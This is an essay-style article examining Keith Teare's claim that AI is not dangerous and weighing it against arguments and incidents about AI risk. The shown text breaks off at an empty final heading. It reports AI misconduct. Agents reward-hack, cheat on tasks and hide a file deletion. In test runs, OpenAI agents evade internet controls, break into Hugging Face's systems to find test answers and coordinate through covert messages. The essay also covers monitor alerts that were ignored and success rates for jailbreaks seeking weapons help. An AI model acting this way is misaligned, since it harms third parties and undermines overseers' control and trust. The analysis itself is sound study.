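# Keith Teare's pro-innovation critique of AI existential risk arguments

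## Who Keith Teare is and what he has said about AI risk

Keith Teare (born 1954) is an English-American technology entrepreneur. He publishes *That Was The Week*, a newsletter on technology, start-ups and venture capital, and discusses each issue on a podcast with the writer Andrew Keen. Teare holds that artificial intelligence is not dangerous in itself. In May 2026, in *Can Keith Teare Convince Jonathan Rauch That AI Is Benign?*, Keen described him as "just about the only person in the universe" who thinks so. Teare believes that people can do harm with AI but that the software has no purposes of its own. He also argues that the executives who warn of catastrophe gain from their warnings, and that governments that slow AI down make their citizens poorer.

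### Career and interests

Teare has worked on the consumer internet almost from its start. In the 1990s he was involved in Cyberia, Britain's first internet café, and Easynet, an early provider of internet access to households. His next notable venture, RealNames, offered a way to address websites in many languages. It closed in 2002 and blamed Microsoft. The news site TechCrunch came out of Archimedes Ventures, which Teare ran with Michael Arrington. Keen credits Teare as a co-founder of TechCrunch in *That Sounds Incredibly Boring*, but Arrington said in 2018 that Teare had no part in launching the site. Teare replied that he had never presented himself as its founder.

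He is now founder and chief executive of SignalRank, which runs an index of leading private companies. The business depends on private technology companies and on investors who want to own shares in them, so Teare has a commercial interest in how freely such companies can grow. In a conversation of 15 February 2025, which Keen (2025) published with a transcript, Teare said he had spent most of the week building a system of AI agents for SignalRank. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take a series of actions towards a goal. One of the agents takes a user's question and passes it to others that search a database, draw charts or reason about the answer. Keen mentioned in the same conversation that the venture capitalist Tim Draper has invested in SignalRank.

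Teare attributes Dario Amodei's warnings to what Anthropic, the AI company Amodei heads, stands to gain from them. Readers who find this persuasive should probably also ask what SignalRank stands to gain from Teare's arguments, though such an interest doesn't make an argument wrong.

Teare's belief in progress predates his companies. In *Let Them Eat Intelligence*, Keen calls him a council-estate kid from Yorkshire, and elsewhere he mentions Teare's past in communist activism. Between 1979 and 1996 Teare campaigned against racism in Britain. He published *Under Siege* (1988), a book on racist violence, under the name Keith Tompson because the extreme right was targeting activists. When Keen asked him in February 2025 how a man of the left could cheer for J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, Teare answered that he no longer liked the labels. He said that innovation and economic growth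 go together and that "GDP and social good are correlated", so a progressive who wants people to have good lives has to want growth. By August 2026 he was dismissing the economist Daron Acemoglu's call for a "pro-worker AI" as "complete bullshit". In Keen's paraphrase, Teare thinks the end of the working class is something to celebrate.

### The argument he rejects

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction.

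The usual argument for that fear starts with how modern AI systems are trained. Engineers reward behaviour that scores well rather than programming goals directly, so a system may end up pursuing something they didn't intend. The difference may stay hidden while the system is weak, or while the tests resemble the training. Having money, computing power and influence helps with a very wide range of goals, and so does avoiding being switched off or retrained. A system that plans well enough might therefore resist correction, without any malice, because correction would interfere with its goals. If such systems come to outthink the people in charge of them, nobody may be able to fix the mistake.

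Some versions of the argument add that AI will surpass human intelligence and then improve fast enough to cause an "intelligence explosion". Ruby Thelot, who describes that version in order to criticise it, thinks such warnings belong with older prophecies of apocalypse and deserve little weight in policy. Teare disputes a more basic assumption, that AI is something that can have goals at all. He sees AI as "a tool created by humans" and considers the notion of "the AI in itself" a mistake.

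Much of the vocabulary on each side of the AI risk debate comes from two movements, effective altruism (EA) and effective accelerationism (e/acc). EA tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and part of the movement treats AI catastrophe as a priority. E/acc, whose name is a retort to EA, wants people to develop AI and other technology faster. Teare reaches much the same practical conclusion as the accelerationists, but from a concern with living standards. Not everyone who distrusts EA wants acceleration. A 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, the blog of security technologist Bruce Schneier, tied the fear of extinction partly to EA and to "long-term-ism", the emphasis on the far future, and called the resulting hype "a misguided bet with our future".

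A pause is a halt to the training of more powerful AI systems, either for a set time or indefinitely. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,000 others signed it. About six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the laboratories' work was "still charging ahead", but that the letter had made it more normal to voice deep fears about AI.

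### Whose words they are

The best evidence of what Teare thinks is the editorial in his newsletter, That Was The Week. The newsletter is, in its own description, "editorialized and curated", and much of each issue consists of extracts from other people's articles. In *Hating the Future* (May 2024), Teare reminded new readers that the selections often include things he entirely disagrees with, and that his own view is in the editorial and the weekly video. So an article he reprinted, whether alarming or soothing, is weak evidence of what he believes.

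Much of the accessible record, though, comes from Keen. He introduces each episode with a few paragraphs, writing as Teare's debating opponent but also as someone who wants people to listen. He tells readers to take their "ideological medicine" and sums up Teare's policy for displaced workers as letting them eat intelligence. Some episodes have longer lists of takeaways, which mix short quotations from Teare with a lot of paraphrase. Keen said in February 2025 that he was using AI "more and more to summarize these conversations", so some of the notes may not even be in his own words.

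Keen's paraphrases can overstate what Teare has done or said. In *Kill Bill or Kill Keith?*, in July 2026, Keen credited Teare with opening the world's first internet café, though the café, Cyberia, is usually described only as Britain's first. More seriously, Keen may have overstated Teare's central claim. In the spring of 2026 Teare said "AI is not dangerous", and Keen, in *Let's Just Say It Out Loud*, expanded this to mean that AI is not dangerous even "in the wrong hands". Within weeks Teare was saying that what a human does with AI is exactly what *is* dangerous. He may have changed his mind in between, but it seems likelier that the phrase about wrong hands was never his, and it would be unfair to hold him to it.

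Transcripts are better, but only some episodes have one, and the February 2025 transcript appears to be machine-generated. It writes SignalRank as "Single Rank" and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as "DeepSea", and it seems to merge one of Teare's answers into one of Keen's questions. It is reliable for the general argument but less reliable for exact wording.

It has also become harder to treat Teare's own publications as direct statements of his views. In June 2026, while Keen was away in Europe, Teare recorded an episode with a bot that imitated him. The next month he used AI to write a book, *Who Owns Intelligence*, in under a week. He has no qualms about this and called the book "a realization of my individual self". Readers can accept that he stands behind its contents without assuming that he weighed each sentence.

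### His positions from 2023 to September 2026

- In 2023, the year of the open letter, Teare argued against a pause.
- In a 2024 editorial in That Was The Week he contrasted American "pessimism around technology and science" with the Bay Area's faith in "Accelerated Innovation", and wrote of AI and the area's other technologies that "their potential is real".
- On 15 February 2025, as the transcript records, he welcomed Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit, which put the opportunities of AI ahead of its safety, as "a breath of fresh air" for Europe.
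- In the spring of 2026 he declared that "AI is not dangerous"; the further claim that the only danger lies in believing in danger is Keen's summary.
- In mid-May 2026 he told Jonathan Rauch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, that "the dangers are human, not AI", a line that Keen quotes directly.
- In June 2026, after the US Commerce Department had told OpenAI and Anthropic that they needed approval for whom they sold their most advanced models to, Keen, in *Payback's a Bitch, Baby!*, quoted Teare's complaint that the companies had themselves "invited the government into the room".
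- In July 2026, by Keen's account, he described the enemies of AI as mostly "good people" caught up in technological change, and opposed a bill in Congress that would require a kill switch.
- In August 2026 Keen asked him three times what government should do while AI eliminates jobs, and Teare finally said: "Allow it to happen."
- On 13 September 2026, with the leaders of three rival AI companies calling for a slowdown, he said that "AI is not dangerous, period".

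Several other statements come from undated episodes. In episode 1762, which judging by its number came well before those of 2026, Teare acknowledges, according to Keen, that AI might be the most important development in technology since the internet. In another, the two discuss how AI is, in Keen's words, "now unstoppable". In a third, Keen calls Teare a "techno-determinist" for whom $3 trillion of investment in AI is "predestined" and bound to benefit humanity. Keen also says that Teare devoted an issue of the newsletter to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's claim that campaigners had orchestrated a panic about AI, and that he compared Amodei to a teenager from a religious home who wants sex now and feels guilty about it.

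Teare's emphasis seems to have shifted between February 2025 and 2026. At first he complained mainly that safety regulation was badly hurting Europe. American companies held back their AI products there because each had to pass through layers of approval. He was also unenthusiastic about the politics, calling Vance's address "an economic speech masquerading as a policy speech" and attributing America's new confidence to its relative economic decline against China. Someone could believe all of that and still think AI carries serious risks. His 2026 claim that AI is not dangerous at all is much stronger, because it would mean that safety regulation has no benefit.

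Teare gave his fullest position of 2026 in September. Amodei had published an essay warning that humans could lose control of AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk had joined him in calling for a slowdown. According to Keen's notes to *Shut Up or Shut Down?* (2026), Teare blamed weak leaders for being swayed by an employee who had resigned after six weeks, written an essay and gone on television. He apparently meant Jacob Coxon. News of Coxon's resignation had spread so widely that Lichtenberg wrote *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) to explain why earlier alarms had not.

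Keen writes in his introduction that Teare "recognizes its potential danger", but according to the takeaways on the same page, Teare denies there is any danger. These statements are consistent only if the first is conditional. Teare argued that if AI reaches recursive self-improvement, where each system builds a better successor, and if humans cannot control the process and the agents it produces are malicious, then slowing down makes no sense, since "there's no speedometer. It's either on or off". By this reasoning, someone who accepts all those premises should want a ban, with no Anthropic and no sale of its shares to the public. Teare accepts none of them, because he thinks AI is not an independent actor, so he would leave the technology alone. He also argued that monitoring, kill switches and investigations modeled on those for air crashes don't solve the problem if it is real.

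This is a good argument against someone who is certain of catastrophe and asks for a six-month delay, but it is much weaker against someone who is unsure. A person who thinks there is, say, a one-in-ten chance that such systems will escape control can consistently want time to test them before deciding on a ban, and monitoring to find out whether that danger is real. The word "malicious" also makes the position Teare criticizes easier to dismiss, since the usual argument requires only a capable system with the wrong goal. Keen agreed with his logic but replied that the real world is "forever half-pregnant", and that with so much of the American economy now dependent on AI investment, nobody was likely to choose either of the pure options.

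## How language models work: Teare's claim that the danger is human

Teare believes AI is not an independent actor because of how he thinks large language models work. These models are neural networks that engineers train first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and complete tasks. Teare explained his view most fully in May 2026, when he and Keen had Jonathan Rauch on the podcast. Rauch raised what Keen called five "buckets of doom": disruption of the labour market, political upheaval, harm to mental health and cognition, malicious people using AI, and an AI that becomes conscious, sets its own agenda and kills everyone.

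Teare's answer, as Keen reports it in the notes to the episode, runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model trains on words and only words. Training produces a graph of probabilities, which records how close one word is to another.
2. When someone asks a question, the system uses those probabilities to put out an answer word by word.
3. So it has no awareness and no plan. It is a very big, very fast calculator.
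4. It can do only what people permit it to do.
5. Any danger therefore lies in what people do with it.

Even if all of this is right, it deals only with the last of Rauch's worries. Software with no awareness or plans can still put people out of work or help someone make a weapon. Teare didn't really dispute this. He accepted that the short-term disruption to jobs would be significant, and he and Rauch agreed that people may well handle the technology irresponsibly. But he denied that the software could be the source of the trouble.

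### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. During the first stage of training, the model does this for passages that people wrote, and a program checks the probability *p* it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is a half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The program then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across an enormous amount of text.

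Teare is right that the process is statistical and that the answer comes out a word at a time, but his graph of how close word A is to word B misdescribes how the model chooses each word. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should probably be "are", but a system based only on which words tend to appear near each other would often choose "is", because the nearest noun is "cabinet". A language model uses the whole passage. Predicting text that wasn't in its training data, such as the result of a new sum, is also easier if something inside the network can work out the answer. Training produces that part without anyone writing it by hand, and researchers only partly understand it.

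Producing one word at a time also doesn't rule out planning, since people type one word at a time and still plan. Current models often write out long reasoning before they act, and each new word depends on the reasoning so far, so the text can contain a plan regardless of what happens inside the network.

Rauch objected that the brain also consists of dumb neurons, yet something emerges from them. His objection shows that Teare can't conclude that the whole has no plan from the simplicity of its parts without saying which arrangements of simple parts can plan and which can't. It doesn't show that language models think. By Keen's account, Teare didn't try to draw that distinction, and replied that humans constrain what the AI can do, so the agency is human. This is a separate argument, and if it works, it would work just as well for a conscious, scheming machine, so the point about counting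 words would add nothing.

The calculator comparison also fits badly with Teare's own experience. In February 2026 he told Keen that he had stopped using software he had built himself "because the OpenAI agents were better". A user can give an agent a loosely worded job and let it choose the steps, which isn't possible with a calculator.

### What training on tasks adds

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. As well as imitating what people wrote, the model gets better at reaching an outcome, though the score is only a stand-in for the outcome the engineers intended.

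In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025) retold a well-known example of how this goes wrong. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was working at OpenAI in 2016 when researchers there trained a program to steer a boat in a racing video game. The program earned points for hitting targets. Instead of finishing the race, it drove the boat in circles to hit the same target repeatedly, while the boat crashed into walls and caught fire. Nobody had told the program to do this, and it had no language in which to form a desire.

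Clark goes a little too far in seeing no difference between that boat and a language model trained to be helpful. Unlike the boat program, a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so it may be able to recognize that a shortcut isn't what its users meant. Whether it avoids the shortcut depends on what training rewarded.

The boat also shows why the argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on AI being conscious. A capable system with the wrong goal is enough, and a system can have a goal in this sense without experiencing anything, as a chess program does when it steers towards checkmate. When an audience asked Clark whether it mattered to him if AI systems were really self-aware, he said it was "not load-bearing at all". He fears complex behaviour that developers can neither fully explain nor predict, and he said his policy ideas are the same whether the system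 is conscious or only acting like a person.

Even if Teare is entirely right about consciousness, most of Rauch's fifth worry survives. Keen's wording of that worry combined consciousness with the hostile agenda, which gave Teare an easier target. Teare could also fairly cite Clark's language as an example of the mythology he complains about. Clark called AI systems "true creatures" and compared them to a hammer that comes off the production line and announces that it is a hammer. He also predicted that a self-aware system would "surely" come to think about how it might want to be designed, though he admitted that no system does this today.

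### An agent with permission to send email

Teare's argument therefore depends mostly on permission. He compares AI to a prisoner whose jailers decide where the doors are. It can send email, for example, only if it is given access. This accurately describes how engineers build agents. The model itself only produces text, and no message goes out unless a separate program reads that text, finds a request to send one, and sends it.

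But suppose the owner of a small building firm lets an AI agent read and send her email, and asks it to get the overdue invoices paid by Friday. One customer hasn't paid because the owner agreed by phone to wait for the money until she had fixed a leak. The agent has no record of the call. It writes to the customer threatening legal action, and when the customer doesn't answer, it writes to the customer's employer. The owner would never have approved either message, but she had given the agent permission to send email, and it didn't bypass any restriction she had set.

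She could limit the agent to a list of addresses, which would stop the letter to the employer but not the threat. Approving every message herself would stop both if she read them carefully, but an owner who reads everything saves little time and will probably start clicking "approve" without looking. Permission limits the kind of action but leaves each choice within that kind to the model, and people use agents so that they don't have to make those choices.

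Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users of agents misbehaving. An automatic classifier put 1,566 under overeagerness and 73 under unauthorised communication. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job, so the collection can't show how often agents go wrong. It also gives Teare's view some support, since almost four-fifths of the cases caused no real damage or only a loss the user could recover, though the classifier rated 121 as severe.

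### Equal permissions, unequal behaviour

If permissions determined what an agent does, agents with the same permissions should behave similarly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, is a fair test of this. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

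OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The models faced the same scenarios, so most of the difference presumably comes from the models themselves.

Teare could correctly answer that people trained those models. The low scores are also good evidence for him, because they suggest that a developer who tries can remove most of the cheating. At 0.8%, though, an agent still cheats on about eight in every thousand such tasks. A developer who has to train a system not to cheat also has a different sort of problem from a calculator manufacturer. None of this shows that the same systems would try to seize power, and wrongly deleting a file does far less harm than extinction would.

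Some of the cheating also breaks explicit rules. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules expressly prohibit. The researchers had not prompted any model to cheat, but they still found examples by hand. They used these to check an automated monitor, and they treat the monitor's counts as a lower bound.

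### The agents that left their tests

The evidence hardest to reconcile with Teare's claim came in the summer of 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. Hendrix (2026) reports in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that the company said "an autonomous AI agent system" had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

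In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes testing its models' cybersecurity skills with some of the usual safeguards reduced. The agents got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, largely to look for answers to the test. Agents that should have worked alone found a way to leave each other messages and began to divide up the work. Of the test problems they discussed in those messages, 93% came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then went back to the goal.

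The agents acted without malice, and their behavior doesn't settle whether they were aware. They were like the boat in the video game, but far more skilled. OpenAI describes them getting in each other's way, and much of their effort did nothing to improve their scores, so they weren't a single mastermind. But they shared out tasks and waited for each other's signals, so it is hard to say they had no plan. OpenAI wrote that such agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded this was as much a failure of alignment, the effort to make a system pursue what its makers intend, as a failure of security.

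According to Keen's notes, Teare holds that an AI cannot take actions it has not been permitted to take. OpenAI had not permitted these actions. Flaws in the software left a way out, and people are responsible for those flaws, but this supports Teare's claim only if "permitted" means "not successfully prevented", a sense in which every escaped prisoner was permitted to escape.

Anthropic's incidents fit Teare's claim better. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had compromised the systems of three real organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* adds a fourth case,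 from January 2026, and reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats them as one problem in how companies obtain their tests rather than four separate model failures.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, also blames people for the OpenAI incident. He calls the experiments reckless and argues that the company took a common technology that millions of programmers use with few problems, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and contained it poorly. This is probably a better defence of "the danger is human" than the one Teare gave Rauch, because it doesn't depend on models being simple. But it changes what the slogan means.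 Teare was talking about people using AI as a tool to do harm, while Newport is talking about people who build and test a system carelessly and then lose control of what it does. Those who warn of catastrophe have long worried about that kind of human failure.

### Who caught it, and when

Teare drew a different lesson in July. By Keen's account, he said that OpenAI had caught, stopped and reported the incident faster than any regulator could. He used it as an example of how government can't keep up with technology.

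Part of this is right. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company went public on 21 July. It's difficult to imagine an outside government inspector doing better. But Hugging Face, the victim, had already announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI's agents had been inside its systems for about eight days by the time of OpenAI's alert.

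There had also been earlier signs, which Teare can't have known about because OpenAI published its findings only in late August. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop.

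A regulator could also be useful without detecting problems faster than OpenAI's security team. It might set the standard of isolation that a company must meet before it tests such a model, or require the company to stop when an alarm goes off. Teare's comparison doesn't show whether governments could write such rules well. He also concedes, by praising the company for catching its agents, that they were doing something that needed to be caught.

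Teare could find better support in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. It includes 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. METR also judges that today's agents are far from able to keep a copy of themselves running against a determined effort to shut it down. For now, human guardrails can work if people set them up and pay attention to them. OpenAI had the alarm on 27 June, but its staff let the test continue.

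### Dangerous people and human guardrails

Teare said in April that AI is not dangerous and in May that the danger is human. These statements are consistent if "dangerous" means "liable to cause trouble without anyone's help", which is presumably what he meant. But people don't normally use the word that way. Dynamite, for example, has no intentions, but it is dangerous because it multiplies the harm that a careless or spiteful person can do.

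A capable AI system can do the same. Gray Swan also measures how well models' safeguards hold up against people who try to get help with biological weapons. It puts the chance that a single attempt succeeds at 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Anyone who takes Teare's May statement seriously should care about those success rates and about who can use which system, even if no model ever has a goal of its own. His April statement, by contrast, suggests there is nothing to guard against.

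The claim also fits poorly with a complaint he made in the April episode about a video in which *The Economist* asked how to control the men who control AI. According to Keen's notes, Teare thought that judging the industry by its chief executives was like judging a film by its leading actor's personality. But if the danger is human, it seems sensible to look at the people who decide what the models may do.

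A more serious difficulty is that every guardrail in Teare's argument is a human decision about which tools to connect, how to isolate a test or when to stop one. In an episode dated 10 May, he told Keen that one can be confident in the potential of technology, but "You can't be confident about human decision-making." In the same episode he described the making of history as a pyramid, with a few people at the top who have far more influence than everyone below. If he is right on both points, the guardrails depend on a small group whose judgement nobody can be confident in.

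Teare might reply that when someone makes a mistake, others notice and the next version is better. OpenAI did tighten its systems after July. This is a reasonable answer for mistakes that people can still fix, but Rauch's fifth worry was about a mistake that would leave no one able to fix it. To rule that out, Teare has to rely on the claim that a word-counting machine can't pursue anything, but OpenAI's agents pursued the answers to a test for much of July.

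## The motives of those who warn: companies, campaigners and the media

Many of the people who build AI warn about it, which is puzzling if it is no more dangerous than a calculator. Teare argues that they benefit from warning about it. He has said this about Amodei and Altman, and he has taken seriously the claim that rich donors are behind a campaign of panic.

### Selling doubt

According to Keen, before Teare and Rauch discussed any particular fear about AI, Teare said that whenever people are unsure about a major new technology, someone finds a way to make money from the doubt. He gave nuclear power and climate change as earlier cases. He conceded that the fears about AI have some basis, because nobody could sell them if they were unreasonable, but he complained that the sellers make bad outcomes look more probable than they are.

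This is a sensible reason for caution, but Teare can't call a probability exaggerated without some idea of the true one. His idea of it comes from his belief that language models only count words, so his point about business models depends on that technical argument. The concession is also hard to reconcile with "AI is not dangerous, period", since a fear is reasonable only if there is some danger.

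Teare's two precedents support different conclusions. Fear of nuclear accidents probably did lead countries to burn more coal, which has killed far more people than reactors have. But the planet is warming much as climate scientists said it would, and the best-known promoters of doubt about climate change were oil companies, which paid for claims that the danger was uncertain.

People who want opposite policies also make similar claims about motives. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares AI executives with tobacco executives, and objects that a politician who praised the industry's voluntary rules later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. Teare thinks the warnings brought too much government, while AlgorithmWatch thinks they brought too little, so they can't both be right about what the companies were trying to get.

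### Amodei's alleged pitch

In April 2026 Teare said that Amodei's warnings were a business strategy. As Keen reports it, the strategy is to argue that AI is too dangerous for anyone else to control, so the government should trust and back Anthropic without overseeing it. Teare contrasted Amodei with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in Teare's view acknowledges a risk and then immediately explains what he is doing about it.

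By June, according to Keen, Teare was instead arguing that Amodei and Altman had spent over a year "crying wolf" to get the government involved and create a regulatory moat against competitors. He later said much the same about the companies' support for the kill-switch bill. Such a moat is a form of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The moat only works if the rules are binding, and those rules would apply to Anthropic too, so a company that wants one has to accept some oversight, which Teare had said in April that Amodei was trying to avoid.

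The moat theory predates Teare's version. In *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, published on Stratechery in the autumn of 2023, the technology analyst Ben Thompson looked at who had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. There were 81 signatories from Google, 30 from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic and seven from Microsoft. Meta had two, both junior, and Apple and Amazon had none. Thompson observed that the companies ahead in AI seemed the most eager to alarm Washington, and that they weren't concerned enough to stop work.

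The pattern is real, but it may also exist because people who took AI seriously early were both more likely to fear it and more likely to be ahead by 2023. Amodei's concern came before his company. He was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed, though that paper dealt with accidents rather than extinction. Hassabis is an awkward contrast because he also signed the 2023 statement.

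Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published the same week as Thompson's article, replied that not every safety rule is regulatory capture and that challengers were also asking for government intervention. Amazon and Meta, which had barely appeared among the signatories, joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in agreeing to let governments test their models before release. The agreement wasn't binding, so the companies gave up little by making it.

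### What Anthropic has asked for

In January 2026, Amodei set out his position in a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his prediction that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. Teare's suspicion is easy to understand here, because an employer could read the prediction about jobs as an advertisement for Anthropic's product.

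But Amodei's essay also does what Teare praises Hassabis for doing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei calls for better guardrails on models, more alignment research and bold economic policy. He wants governments to start with transparency laws and cites California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Both laws put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they do little to protect Anthropic, which has to comply, from small competitors that are mostly exempt.

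The laws are light, however, and Amodei's critics on the safety side think they are too light. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, Shakeel Hashim notes that Amodei expects powerful AI within one or two years, while SB 53 came almost three years after ChatGPT. Hashim argues that if Amodei believed his own forecast, he would push for binding rules now. He adds that Anthropic has weakened bills before, and that the proposals are so modest that readers can easily dismiss the warnings as hype. This is better evidence for Teare's April accusation than anything in Keen's notes, although Hashim draws the opposite conclusion and wants Anthropic to ask for more regulation.

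Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, has a similar complaint about a later Anthropic report, *When A.I. Builds Itself*. A passage reposted in *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* calls the company's approach "doom trolling". The report seemed to ask for a worldwide pause but said only that slowing down would be right "if it were possible", and that Anthropic would have to keep going while less cautious developers did. A company can use that reasoning to justify continuing indefinitely. Yet Newport also accepts reports that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic sincerely believe humanity's fate depends on winning the race, and he thinks their sincerity makes them reckless.

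Anthropic's dealings with the government fit only half of Teare's description. The company clearly wanted to limit the government's control, since it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. But by refusing, it risked a $200 million contract and the government's backing, and it lost that backing when the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic was asking a full appeals court to reconsider a ruling that upheld the label. Amodei has meanwhile given $1 million of his own money to Public First, a political fund that supports AI safety, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. The donation doesn't show whether he is buying influence for Anthropic or supporting something he believes in.

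Thompson has since softened his view. When Anthropic announced in 2026 that its newest model was too powerful to release publicly, he wrote that the company's history gave people reason for cynicism, but that in the fable of the boy who cried wolf "the wolf did come in the end". Vance had repeated the moat theory in his Paris speech. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that a year later a new model led officials in his own administration to reconsider AI safety. The columnist discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic.

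### The "Panic Campaign"

Teare devoted an issue of his newsletter to communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's claim of an orchestrated panic, and she also joined him and Keen on the podcast to discuss it. The notes from Keen On America are undated, but Ilya Sutskever appears in them as OpenAI's *former* chief scientist, so the episode dates from after May 2024. The supposed campaign also appears there as that week's big news in Silicon Valley, which would fit November 2025, when David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, promoted her research. Keen wasn't sure how far outsiders should trust her, though he admitted that her analysis "isn't entirely absurd".

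Weiss-Blatt had been making the case since at least Weiss-Blatt (2023), *The AI Dilemma’s Panic-as-a-Business*, where she accused the makers of a presentation on AI of frightening people with monsters and dubious survey statistics. She later added evidence about money. In Techdirt's *2023*, her review of that year, she put the funding for work on existential risk from AI at half a billion dollars. By November 2025 her figure was more than $1 billion. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Weiss-Blatt traced much of it to a few donors close to effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most. She mapped hundreds of organisations and concluded that the movement was top-down.

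Other reporting supports Weiss-Blatt's account of the funding. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously, which created a supply of staff for AI companies, think tanks and the federal government. It also reports that campaigners have more recently begun paying popular video makers. ControlAI, one such group, got just over 8,000 views for everything on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy* summarises Weiss-Blatt's further claim that such groups test their messages on the public and tailor them for politicians.

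Political campaigns, charities and companies all routinely test messages and pay for publicity, but readers should know who is paying. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* reasonably makes a similar request, that journalists reflect how much effective altruists and the related rationalist community shape the discussion. The donors on Weiss-Blatt's map also have more complicated interests than it suggests, because Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried all invested in Anthropic in its early years.

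Sacks went much further, claiming that "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied in Roytburg's article that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which aren't the fears the billionaires talk about. Weiss-Blatt's own newsletter supports Adelstein. In an issue listed on Reletter, she reports on a study that found the public neither concerned nor mobilised by doomsday warnings, after years of campaigning about extinction. The donors may well have shaped what think tanks and officials discuss, but they can hardly have caused general hostility to AI with a message that most people ignored.

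The response to Jacob Coxon's resignation is also hard to explain by money. Fortune (2026) reports that his post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's nearly identical post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, had about one million in its first two days. Obsolete attributes the difference to timing, because Coxon posted after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. It also doubts that any paid campaign could draw that many views in a day.

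### Good deeds and economic growth

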